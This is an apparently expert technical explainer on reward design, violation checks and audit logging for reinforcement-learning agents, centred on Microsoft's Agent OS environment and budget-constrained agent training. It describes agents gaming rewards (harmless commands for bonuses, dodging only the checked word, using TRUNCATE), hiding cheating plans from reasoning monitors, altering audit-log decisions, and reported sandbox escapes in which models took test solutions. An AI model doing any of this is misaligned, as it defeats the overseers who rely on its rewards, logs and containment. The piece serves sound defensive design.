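| High violation, blocked | −0.1 − 50 = −50.1 | No |
| Critical violation, blocked | −0.1 − 100 = −100.1 | Yes |

### What the default rewards encourage

The episode totals below are not Microsoft's figures. They follow from the defaults by simple arithmetic.

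An agent can earn the maximum reward of 100 × 10.9 = 1,090 without doing anything useful, by sending a harmless command such as `SELECT 1`, which returns the number 1, on all 100 steps. A better task reward on the same scale would help only a little. If a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, a correct step would earn 10.9 and a wrong but clean step 9.9.

The penalty of 0.1 per step is supposed to encourage efficiency, but the clean-step bonus is 100 times as large. The specification also doesn't end the episode when the task is complete. An agent that finishes after five steps can earn another 95 × 10.9 = 1,035.5 by sending harmless commands until the time limit.

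Clean steps earn so much that ending the episode is a strong deterrent early on. A critical violation on the first step gives a total of −100.1 instead of 1,090. A critical violation on the last step lowers the total by only 111, since the agent has no later reward to lose.

For an untrained agent, the effect can be the opposite. If almost everything it tries is a blocked medium violation, it would receive about −1,010 over 100 steps, whereas a critical violation on the first step would end the episode at −100.1. Harmless commands would earn it much more, but until it finds them, the most serious kind of violation gives it a higher total reward than continuing.

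Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, a second draft, describes the same environment with different rules:

| | Fast-Path specification | Audit specification |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a low violation | 10 | 5 recommended |
| Blocked violation | Same penalty as an executed one | Smaller penalty recommended |
| Bonus of 10 | For each clean, successful step | For completing an episode successfully |
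| Successful episode | At least one clean, successful step | No critical violations |

The timing of the bonus matters most. If the agent receives it once per episode, 100 harmless commands earn 100 × 0.9 + 10 = 100 instead of 1,090. The definition of a successful episode also matters for reading the statistics, because the Fast-Path version counts an episode with 99 medium violations and one clean step as a success.

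The recommendation to penalise blocked violations less makes sense, because a blocked action does no direct harm. But with the default task reward, the Fast-Path formula penalises them more. A medium violation that goes ahead with a warning returns a result and scores −9.1, while a blocked one scores −10.1.

The running total can also mislead a developer, because in the order above the environment updates `total_reward` before it adds the bonus. After 100 clean steps, the logged total would be 90, although the agent received 1,090.

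A developer can change all the default values. A reasonable start is to set the clean-step bonus to zero and give a task reward only for completed work. The developer also needs a wrapper that ends the episode when the agent completes the task. Otherwise, the step penalty continues until step 100 no matter when the agent finishes.

### PolicyReward and its floor

PolicyReward scores a whole task attempt instead of a single step. By default, success earns 1 and failure earns 0. A clean attempt receives a bonus of 5, and the penalties for low, medium, high and critical violations are 1, 10, 50 and 100. PolicyReward then clips the score to between −100 and 100.

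| Attempt | Before the limits | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean success | 6 | 6 |
| Clean failure | 5 | 5 |
| Success with one low violation | 0 | 0 |
| Success with one high violation | −49 | −49 |
| Success with one critical violation | −99 | −99 |
| Success with two critical violations | −199 | −100 |
| Success with ten critical violations | −999 | −100 |

A failure with no violations earns five-sixths as much reward as a success with no violations, and more than a success with one trivial violation. A second critical violation lowers the reward by only 1 more, and later ones don't lower it further. If the attempt has already failed, even the second has no effect. An agent that has broken one critical rule therefore has almost no incentive to avoid breaking more before the attempt ends.

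The floor also undermines the tutorial's "conservative" settings, which Microsoft recommends for early training. These settings double the critical penalty to 200 and the high penalty to 100 but leave the floor at −100. A success with one critical violation then scores −100, barely lower than before, and a success with one high violation scores −99, so the stricter settings almost erase the difference between the two levels. A developer has to lower or remove the floor to avoid this.

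A multiplicative mode halves the task reward if there is any violation. It ignores the number and severity of violations, so deleting a table has the same effect on the reward as a minor breach. When the task reward is negative, an attempt with a violation can score higher than a clean one. For example, a task reward of −20 becomes −20 + 5 = −15 if the attempt is clean and −20 × 0.5 = −10 if it includes a violation.

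The learning algorithm affects how much the small gap between 5 and 6 matters. The package's examples use GRPO, an algorithm that runs several attempts at the same task and compares their rewards. In its standard form, it subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation. Two groups of four attempts show the effect:

| Rewards in the group | Values GRPO learns from |
|---|---|
| 6, 6, 5, 5 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
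| 6, 6, 5, −100 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.56, −1.73 |

When all four attempts are clean, the bonus cancels out and GRPO clearly favours the successes. But if one attempt has a blocked critical violation, GRPO rates the clean failure almost as highly as the successes. So while violations are common, the agent mainly learns to avoid them, and it learns the task properly only later.

### When the violation check fails

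The rule engine can report violations to GovernedEnvironment as they happen. If the engine does not support this, the environment fetches recent violations from it after each action. If this fails, Microsoft's specification requires the environment to log the error and continue as though there were no violations.

When a critical rule is set to warn about an action but let it run, the reward should be −99.1 and the episode should end. If the request for violations fails, the reward is 10.9 and the episode continues. For a blocked action, the same failure changes the reward from −100.1 to −0.1.

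This conflicts with the same specification's requirement that all failures follow "fail-closed principles", meaning an error should lead to the safer outcome. The rule engine may still have blocked the action, so the failure does not necessarily cause immediate harm. But it gives the agent the wrong reward and leaves the violation out of the environment's counts.

A developer could easily miss the problem because the environment logs the error at the DEBUG level, which the tutorial hides by setting Python's logging to INFO. If the request succeeds but a violation has no severity, the environment treats it as low, so an unlabelled critical violation would not end the episode.

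It would be safer to mark the step as unchecked, leave it out of the training data and truncate the episode. If the error keeps happening, training should stop.

GovernedRunner has a stricter setting, `fail_on_violation`, but it is off by default. When it is on, a blocked action raises an error that ends the attempt. The runner catches the error and records a failure, so training continues with the next task.

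### What the agent can observe

The tutorial describes the observation as the current task. Its sample tasks are complete database commands, such as `SELECT name FROM users WHERE id = 42`. An agent could earn the full default reward by copying its observation.

The environment does not have to show the agent how much it has spent. Suppose the limit is $50, each command costs $1, and going over the limit is a blocked medium violation. The agent earns 50 × 10.9 = 545 on its first 50 commands. If it sends the same command 50 more times, it loses 50 × 10.1 = 505, leaving a total of 40. Unless the agent can remember its earlier commands, the 51st step may look the same as the first. Adding the remaining budget to the task text would let it switch to free actions before it goes over the limit.

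The agent may also not learn why an action failed, because violations go into `info`, which standard algorithms do not learn from. A wrapper could add a short message to the next observation, such as "blocked: spending limit reached".

Microsoft's specification requires compatibility with Gymnasium and Stable-Baselines3, but its detailed requirements do not include an action space or observation space. The Farama Foundation's documentation lists both as attributes of an environment, and Stable-Baselines3 uses them to build its neural networks. An implementation could therefore return the right five values from `step` and still not work with Stable-Baselines3. Checking for both spaces before a training run would catch this problem.

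The environment also has a `terminated` property, which is true after either termination or truncation. This is convenient for stopping a loop, but if a developer passes it to the learning algorithm instead of the `terminated` flag from `step`, the algorithm treats every time limit as a termination.

Changes to the environment since its release are hard to follow because Microsoft's *Changelog* contains only the notice "Documentation coming soon". Microsoft's *Agent Lightning* page on the Python Package Index lists version 3.6.0 as a public preview whose interface may change.

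### The tutorial's training loop

The tutorial combines the three parts in a sample loop. Its central lines are:

```
state, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
rollout = await runner.step(action, mode="train")
shaped_reward = reward_fn(rollout)
my_agent.update(state, action, shaped_reward)
```

This code runs every action twice, once through the environment and once through the runner, so a command that adds one row to a database would add two, and a spending limit of $50 would cover only $25 of distinct actions.

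The update is also wrong because the first line replaces the old observation with the new one, so the agent learns as if it had chosen the action after seeing the next observation. The update doesn't receive the environment's reward or either flag, so changing GovernedEnvironment's penalties would have no direct effect on what this agent learns.

A developer should choose either GovernedEnvironment or GovernedRunner with PolicyReward. With GovernedEnvironment, the agent should learn from the reward that `step` returns, paired with the observation it had before acting. With the second option, the trainer can call the runner directly, as Microsoft shows in a later example.

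### Testing the claim of zero violations

Microsoft's *Agent Lightning*, the package's own documentation page, supports the claim with these results:

| | Without Agent OS | With Agent OS |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 12.3% | 0.0% |
| Task accuracy | 76.4% | 79.2% |

The page does not name the experiment's model, tasks or rules, give the number of runs, or explain whether the percentages count actions or whole tasks. Without these details, nobody can reproduce the comparison or judge how far it applies.

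The table is older than the toolkit. Imran Siddique (2026), in *[Contrib] Agent-OS Integration* included it when he proposed adding Agent OS to Microsoft Research's trainer in February. Siddique, who created the toolkit, wrote that unsafe actions are "blocked or penalized", but a penalised action may already have done its damage. He later changed the wording in that project's documentation to "0% undetected violations", which is a weaker claim because an agent could break a rule in every episode and still have no undetected violations. The launch post in April returned to the stronger wording.

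If the 0.0% figure counts only executed violations, it is plausible but is little evidence of how the agent behaves, because a rule engine that blocks every forbidden command keeps the figure at zero whatever the agent attempts. The toolkit also counts attempted violations, and an example in the tutorial shows 23 violations in 1,500 task attempts, or about 1.5%.

Even the narrower claim depends on the settings, because Agent OS can warn about an action that breaks a rule and still let it run. The count also includes only violations of rules someone has written. The tutorial's first example forbids `DROP` and `DELETE`, and a later one adds `TRUNCATE`, which empties a table. If the engine checks only the listed commands, an agent in the first example could empty a table with `TRUNCATE` and still receive the bonus for a clean action.

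Siddique attributes the higher accuracy to agents learning to avoid blocked actions, which are dead ends. This could be true, but the difference is only 2.8 percentage points. If each agent was tested on 500 independent tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 points, so a gap this size could easily arise by chance.

Earlier advertising for the rule engine raises a similar question. Agent OS's *A Safety-First Kernel for Autonomous AI Agents* reported violations in 26.67% of cases with safety instructions in the prompt and 0.00% with Agent OS. But the average response also fell from 26.1 tokens (words or parts of words) to 0.5, so the system apparently returned almost nothing in most cases. A system can avoid violations by not answering, so the comparison also needs a measure of useful work.

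A better test would train one agent with the rule engine and one without it, on the same tasks and over several runs. Both agents would then run in a sandbox where the engine records violations but doesn't block them, which would show how often each agent tries to break a rule. A second test with blocking on would show how many violations still take effect and how much work each agent completes.

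### What the audit log should contain

The toolkit's audit log, the Flight Recorder, stores rule checks, tool calls and control signals such as an order to stop. The package converts these entries into "spans", the usual format for tracing what a program did. GovernedEnvironment also records each violation's rule, description, severity, step number and time, and whether the engine blocked the action.

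The `blocked` field separates attempted violations from executed ones, but the required fields do not include the action or the episode number. By default, the spans do not identify the episode either. Their trace identifier contains only a fixed prefix and the agent's name, so it is the same for all of an agent's episodes.

For training, a developer needs a record of every step, including clean ones. It might look like this:

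```
{
  "run": 3, "model_version": 120, "episode": 4812, "step": 7,
  "observation": "List customers who have not paid",
  "proposed_action": "DROP TABLE users",
  "executed_action": null,
  "rules_version": "2026-09-14",
  "check_completed": true,
  "violations": [{"rule": "no_drop", "severity": "critical", "blocked": true}],
  "reward_parts": {"task": 0, "step": -0.1, "violations": -100, "bonus": 0},
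  "terminated": true, "truncated": false
}
```

Anyone reading the reward parts could quickly spot an agent that earns most of its reward from the clean-step bonus. `check_completed` distinguishes a clean step from one where the violation check did not finish. The rules version matters because the same command may be allowed one week and forbidden the next. Comparing model versions shows whether the agent attempts fewer violations as it learns.

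Such logs can contain private data, such as customer names in a query. The package shortens the arguments and results of tool calls to 1,000 characters, and Microsoft's specification recommends removing sensitive fields. Shortening alone does not protect privacy, and it can cut off the part of a long command that broke the rule.

The toolkit can also use a hash chain to make tampering with the log detectable. A hash is a short code computed from a record, and changing the record changes the code. Each entry includes the previous entry's hash, so altering an old entry breaks the link to the next one. Someone who can rewrite the whole log could recompute every hash, so Microsoft also supports storing summary codes elsewhere.

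According to a warning in the audit specification, the hash in version 1.0 leaves out the version of the rules and the identity of whoever approved an action. The specification's list of covered fields also omits the rule engine's decision and the matching rule, so someone could change "deny" to "allow" in the decision field without breaking the chain. The hash does cover a general-purpose `data` field, and a developer can copy the decision, the rule and the rules version into it.

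The log can also lose entries. Governance events wait in a queue of up to 1,024 before export, and when the queue is full, the toolkit discards the oldest. After five failed exports in a row, it stops trying for 60 seconds. At 100 events per second, 6,000 would arrive during that pause, and nearly 5,000 would be lost. The toolkit counts the lost events but does not slow down the agent. This makes sense for a service that has to keep running, but a developer can usually pause a training run until the log works again.

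## Environments for language-model agents

GovernedEnvironment keeps Gymnasium's step function for an agent that writes database commands. Other environments for language models use the same loop, with text in place of most of the numbers. The observation contains the task and the output of the agent's tools, and the action is a message or a tool call. A grader usually gives one reward at the end. The grader can be code that checks the result or a second language model that judges it.

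### The loop in text

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps. The agent carries out a user's request by writing Python programs that call the apps, and the environment returns each program's output as text. The agent ends the episode by declaring the task complete, and receives a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure.

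A language model normally receives the whole conversation so far, which gives it a memory that many simulated robots lack. Under the cleaning robot's rule about the workshop and the kitchen, for example, the model can find the workshop visit in the earlier text, unless the software has cut that part to save space.

One action can also do far more than a robot's motor command. A short program with a loop could send 500 emails in a single step, so a check that runs once per step may count one violation instead of 500. Putting the check in the function that sends each email is safer. For the same reason, Lamb and colleagues count steps, tokens and executed API calls (requests to an app) separately.

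Action masks need adapting too. A mask for CartPole lists two actions, but nobody can list every message a language model might write, so a mask usually covers the choice of tool or the options within a structured call.

The late reward makes rules harder to learn. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in turn 3 of 20, and the grader's penalty leaves the attempt below the average of its GRPO group. The update then makes all 20 turns less likely, including the 19 that were fine. Training needs many attempts, with and without the violation, to separate the effect of turn 3 from that of the other turns.

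### What OpenEnv and NeMo Gym return

OpenEnv is an open framework for such environments. Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* announced it along with a shared hub, run with Meta's PyTorch team, where developers can publish environments. An environment usually runs as a server, and the agent's program sends it actions over a network connection. According to Hugging Face's *Concepts*, the result of a step contains the observation, the reward, a flag named `done`, and metadata.

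The type definitions in Hugging Face's *Core API* match this list. Neither the step response nor the basic observation type has a field for cost or violations. As in Gym before version 0.26, a single flag marks the end of an episode, whether the task ended or time ran out. Combining the two cases matters less for GRPO, which has no value network to estimate reward after a time limit, but the grader still has to score attempts that ran out of time.

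A developer can add a cost field by extending the observation type, which is how OpenEnv environments define their own outputs. However, the observation is meant for the agent, so a violation count there may end up in the model's input. Metadata is a better place for information the developer wants to withhold from the model. In either place, the trainer needs extra code to learn from the cost, as it does with Gymnasium's `info`.

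OpenEnv computes the reward inside the environment with a "rubric". A rubric can combine scores in a weighted sum, use a language model as a judge, or delay scoring until the end of the attempt. A rule can be added to the sum as another score, which makes it a fixed penalty. OpenEnv also has transforms, which resemble wrappers, but they change only what comes out of the environment, so they run too late to block an action. A check that blocks actions belongs in the environment's step function or in the tools.

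In production mode, the server does not offer the web endpoints for reset, step and state. Developers who rely on a check inside `step` should therefore confirm that tool calls still pass through it in this mode.

NVIDIA's *NeMo Gym* defines an environment as a dataset of tasks, a harness that connects the model to the world, a verifier that scores the result, and the state of the current attempt. According to NVIDIA's *resources server* page, each tool returns its result to the model as an observation, and `verify()` returns the reward for the finished attempt. In one NVIDIA example, the reward is 1 if the outcome matches the expected one and 0 otherwise.

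A grader like this gives the same reward for a correct outcome however the agent reached it. The verifier can inspect the final state, so it could detect a deleted file. It would not detect that the agent had emailed a customer list to a stranger and then deleted the message from the sent folder, unless the email tool had recorded the message. The tool is therefore the best place to record a violation, because it can write an entry into the state for `verify()` to read later.

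### Prompts, missing tools, refusals and penalties

Suppose an office agent must not delete files. The simplest way to give it this rule is to write it in the prompt. The model can then take the rule into account before its first action, and the developer can change the rule without retraining. But the environment does not enforce a rule that is only in the prompt.

The developer can instead leave out the `delete_file` tool, which is equivalent to an action mask. This works only if no other tool can delete files. An agent with a general Python tool, for example, can still delete them.

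A third method keeps the tool but refuses the call. Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit* describes how to connect Microsoft's rule engine to the Strands agent framework so that rules can block calls while an agent is in use. A rule can allow a tool call, deny it, or steer the agent with advice. When a rule denies a call, the model receives the reason the developer wrote, such as "File deletion is not permitted". GovernedEnvironment puts the equivalent information in `info` instead.

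The software also denies any call that no rule covers, which is cautious but can leave the model without an explanation. For example, one sample rule allows `send_email` while the number of calls is below five. Once the agent reaches five, the rule no longer matches and the software denies further calls by default. Because no deny rule has matched, the model receives no written reason and may try again. A separate deny rule with the reason "email limit reached" would help it stop.

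Finally, the grader can subtract a penalty for a violation. The penalty affects the model only through training, and the violation still takes effect in the environment. A developer can combine these four methods, for example by stating the rule in the prompt, refusing forbidden calls with a reason, and lowering the reward for each refusal.

### Training agents to stay within a budget

Lamb and colleagues tested whether stating a limit in the prompt is enough, or whether the agent also needs a penalty in training. They used two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. At every turn, the observation included the total and remaining budget. The budget limited steps, tokens or API calls in AppWorld, and turns in BabyAI, a text-based gridworld. They ran eight experiments, one for each combination of model and budget type. In each experiment, they trained a single policy on a range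 of budgets.

Stating the budget in the prompt did not reliably keep the models within it. With a limit of 36 steps in AppWorld, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model completed the task within budget in 37% of attempts, and the smaller model in 19%. Under token limits, the larger model stayed within budget less than half the time. Training on task success alone, with the budget still in the prompt, gave better results than no training, but compliance remained weak.

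The researchers then compared ten ways to make training depend on the budget, seven of which are shown in the table. A "win" means that a method had the highest rate of success within budget at a particular budget. The gap is a method's average distance from the best method, in percentage points.

| Method | What happens when an attempt goes over budget | Wins | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-Mag | Loses an amount that grows with the excess | 3.1% | 14.0 |
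| Trunc | The environment stops it at the limit | 6.6% | 7.6 |
| Rate | Loses a learned price | 3.1% | 7.5 |
| Gate-Neg | Scores −1, even if the task succeeds | 16.1% | 6.0 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | Loses an amount that follows an S-shaped curve | 20.1% | 3.8 |
| Gate | Scores 0, even if the task succeeds | 12.4% | 3.3 |
| Dual | Loses a learned price plus an amount that grows with the excess | 10.8% | 2.9 |

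Rate and Dual adapt the Lagrangian method, with a separate Lagrange multiplier for each budget. If all the budgets were pooled into one constraint, the agent could exceed a tight budget and offset the excess by staying under a looser one.

Gate and Gate-Neg differ only in the score for overspending, which is 0 under Gate and −1 under Gate-Neg, but they encourage different behaviour near the limit. Suppose the agent can stop now and fail within budget, which scores 0 under both. If it continues, it succeeds in time with probability q and otherwise overspends. Under Gate, the expected score for continuing is q, so it is always worth trying. Under Gate-Neg, it is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, so the agent should give up whenever its chance of success is below 50%. This fits the results, in which Gate-Neg generally had the best compliance but Gate completed more tasks within budget.

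Comparing attempts within a group adds to the difference between Gate and Gate-Neg. If two of four attempts fail within budget and two overspend, Gate scores all four as 0, and the agent learns nothing from the group. Gate-Neg scores them 0, 0, −1 and −1. The average is −0.5, so the update favours the attempts that stayed within budget even though none of the four succeeded.

Stopping attempts at the token limit, as Trunc does, worked worse than letting them continue and scoring them 0. Lamb and colleagues suggest that when another attempt in the group succeeded, the agent learns from what it did after the limit. Developers can let an agent exceed a token limit because the overrun uses some computing time, but they could let it break a rule against deleting files only in a simulation.

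I would not draw strong conclusions from the order of the best methods. All methods share the same seed within each setting, so the 0.4-point gap between Dual and Gate could easily come from chance differences between training runs. The evidence for the stronger budget-based rewards is more convincing, because they improved both success within budget and compliance in AppWorld and BabyAI, although no method complied perfectly in every setting.

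### Other limits on tool use

*CAPO* (2026) puts what it learns into the prompt. The task model stays fixed, and a second model learns to rewrite its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each task. The score for a new prompt is

success rate − λ₁ × (excess tool use − limit₁) − λ₂ × (requests to humans − limit₂).

Both multipliers start at 1 and can rise to 10. *CAPO* also trains the task model with GRPO on the same formula, but with fixed weights, so the limits don't affect what the model learns. With λ₁ = 1, a limit of 0.2 adds 0.2 to every attempt's score, and GRPO removes this constant when it subtracts the group average, so a limit of 0.5 would produce the same updates. The limits affect training only when the multipliers adjust to them, as they do for the prompt rewriter.

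A limit on requests to humans also needs care, because a penalty for asking could teach the agent to take risky actions without the required permission.

*GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a benchmark for clinical agents, combines an action mask with a Lagrange multiplier for each constraint, both methods familiar from work on robots. Its training method comes from *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) and standardises reward and costs within each group of attempts before combining them, much as *SafeDojo* does.

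Standardising costs can hide how serious a violation was. If only one attempt in a group of eight has a cost, its standardised cost is about 2.6 whether the original cost was 1 or 100. To preserve this difference, a developer could treat severe violations as a separate constraint with a much lower limit.

There is less evidence about rules that forbid something outright. Lamb and colleagues' experiments concern budgets, and an agent can use part of a budget without breaking a rule. A ban on deleting customer records is a budget of zero. Many methods struggled with a zero budget in Wagner and colleagues' robot experiments, and the same may be true for language-model agents.

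### Learning the rule or the wording of the check

Suppose an environment refuses every database command that contains the word `DROP`, and the agent loses reward for each refusal. The agent soon stops writing such commands. It could have learned to protect data, to avoid the word, or to avoid the word only while the check is running. All three earn the same reward in training, so a falling number of refusals cannot show which one the agent has learned. Other tests can:

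| Test | Learned to protect data | Learned to avoid the word | Learned to avoid it under the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `TRUNCATE` would also empty the table | Avoids it | May use it | May use it |
| A harmless task needs a search for the word "DROP" | Does the search | Avoids the search | Avoids the search |
| The developer switches off the check | Still avoids `DROP` | Still avoids `DROP` | May use `DROP` |

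Lamb and colleagues also measured compliance without a cutoff at the limit, as in the last test. They then tested the agents with budgets they had not trained on, on harder AppWorld tasks with unfamiliar apps, and on ASTRA, a separate personal-assistant benchmark. The stronger methods generally kept their advantage without retraining. This suggests the agents had learned to use the stated budget instead of memorising a few numbers, although ASTRA has the same Python interface as the training tasks.

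An agent can obey a numerical limit without serving the limit's purpose. With a limit of 10 steps, three of the budget-trained agents made about 1.9 API calls per step, compared with about one for the agent trained on success alone. The prompt encouraged them to group calls, so this broke no rule. But if a developer had set the step limit to protect a slow server, the server would receive about 19 calls in ten steps instead of about 10.

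These results leave open whether the same holds for refusals, because many prohibitions, unlike a budget, can't be counted exactly. A developer can make a prohibition more exact by checking what a command does instead of how it is worded. In a simulation, the environment can compare the database before and after each command and treat any lost table as a violation, whichever command caused it. It can also vary the tool names and the wording of refusals between episodes, so that no single phrase predicts the penalty.

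A grader that reads the model's reasoning can create a similar problem. If it penalises the model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without stating the plan. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends hiding the step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that models do not learn to evade the monitors that read it.

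### Isolation from real systems

When an agent in a simulated office deletes the wrong files, no one is harmed, because the next reset restores them. If the same tool call reaches a real company's files, people lose work that a reset can't restore. The environment's designer therefore has to decide which systems each tool can reach, as well as which rules apply to it.

Isolation matters more for agents that write code than for simulated robots, because the code runs on a real computer that may hold passwords or have a network connection. NeMo Gym keeps a separate state for each attempt, which prevents attempts from interfering with one another, but separate states do not by themselves cut the agent off from the internet. That requires running the code in isolation, which also limits the damage from harmful actions that nobody thought to forbid.

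In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted environment during an internal cybersecurity test and reached systems belonging to Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that they accessed test solutions stored there. A grader that only compares answers would give full marks to an attempt that used stolen solutions, and training on that reward would encourage more such attempts. In September, an OpenAI model reached the live internet from another environment designed to be isolated. Monitoring software flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days.

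After the July incident, OpenAI had already paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its research environments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the higher standards caused significant research costs and delays. The expanded monitoring increases the computing needed to run the monitored models by an estimated 20%.

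OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in other industries.

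According to The Indian Express, the accompanying guidelines cover only reinforcement-learning training. They recommend using models from the training run to attack the sandboxes and find weaknesses, storing transcripts where nobody can alter them, and using software that automatically pauses a run after an urgent alert. A pause goes further than ending the episode, after which the next attempt would start in the same faulty environment.

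By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) was advocating frontier training without live internet access and warning against relying on sandboxes alone. OpenAI also tested its upgraded monitoring on a simulation of the July incident. The first alert came about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before Hugging Face was breached in the real incident. OpenAI ran this test itself on an incident it had already studied, so the result is weak evidence of how the monitoring would handle a different one.

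Isolation makes training less realistic. An agent trained only on copies of websites does not use the live web until after training, and differences between the copies and the live web may reveal to the agent that it is being tested. OpenAI's guidelines recommend measuring how often models recognise tests, with thresholds that can block further progress. The company also widens access in stages, from sandboxed research to its own employees and then the public, and requires a safety review before each new stage.
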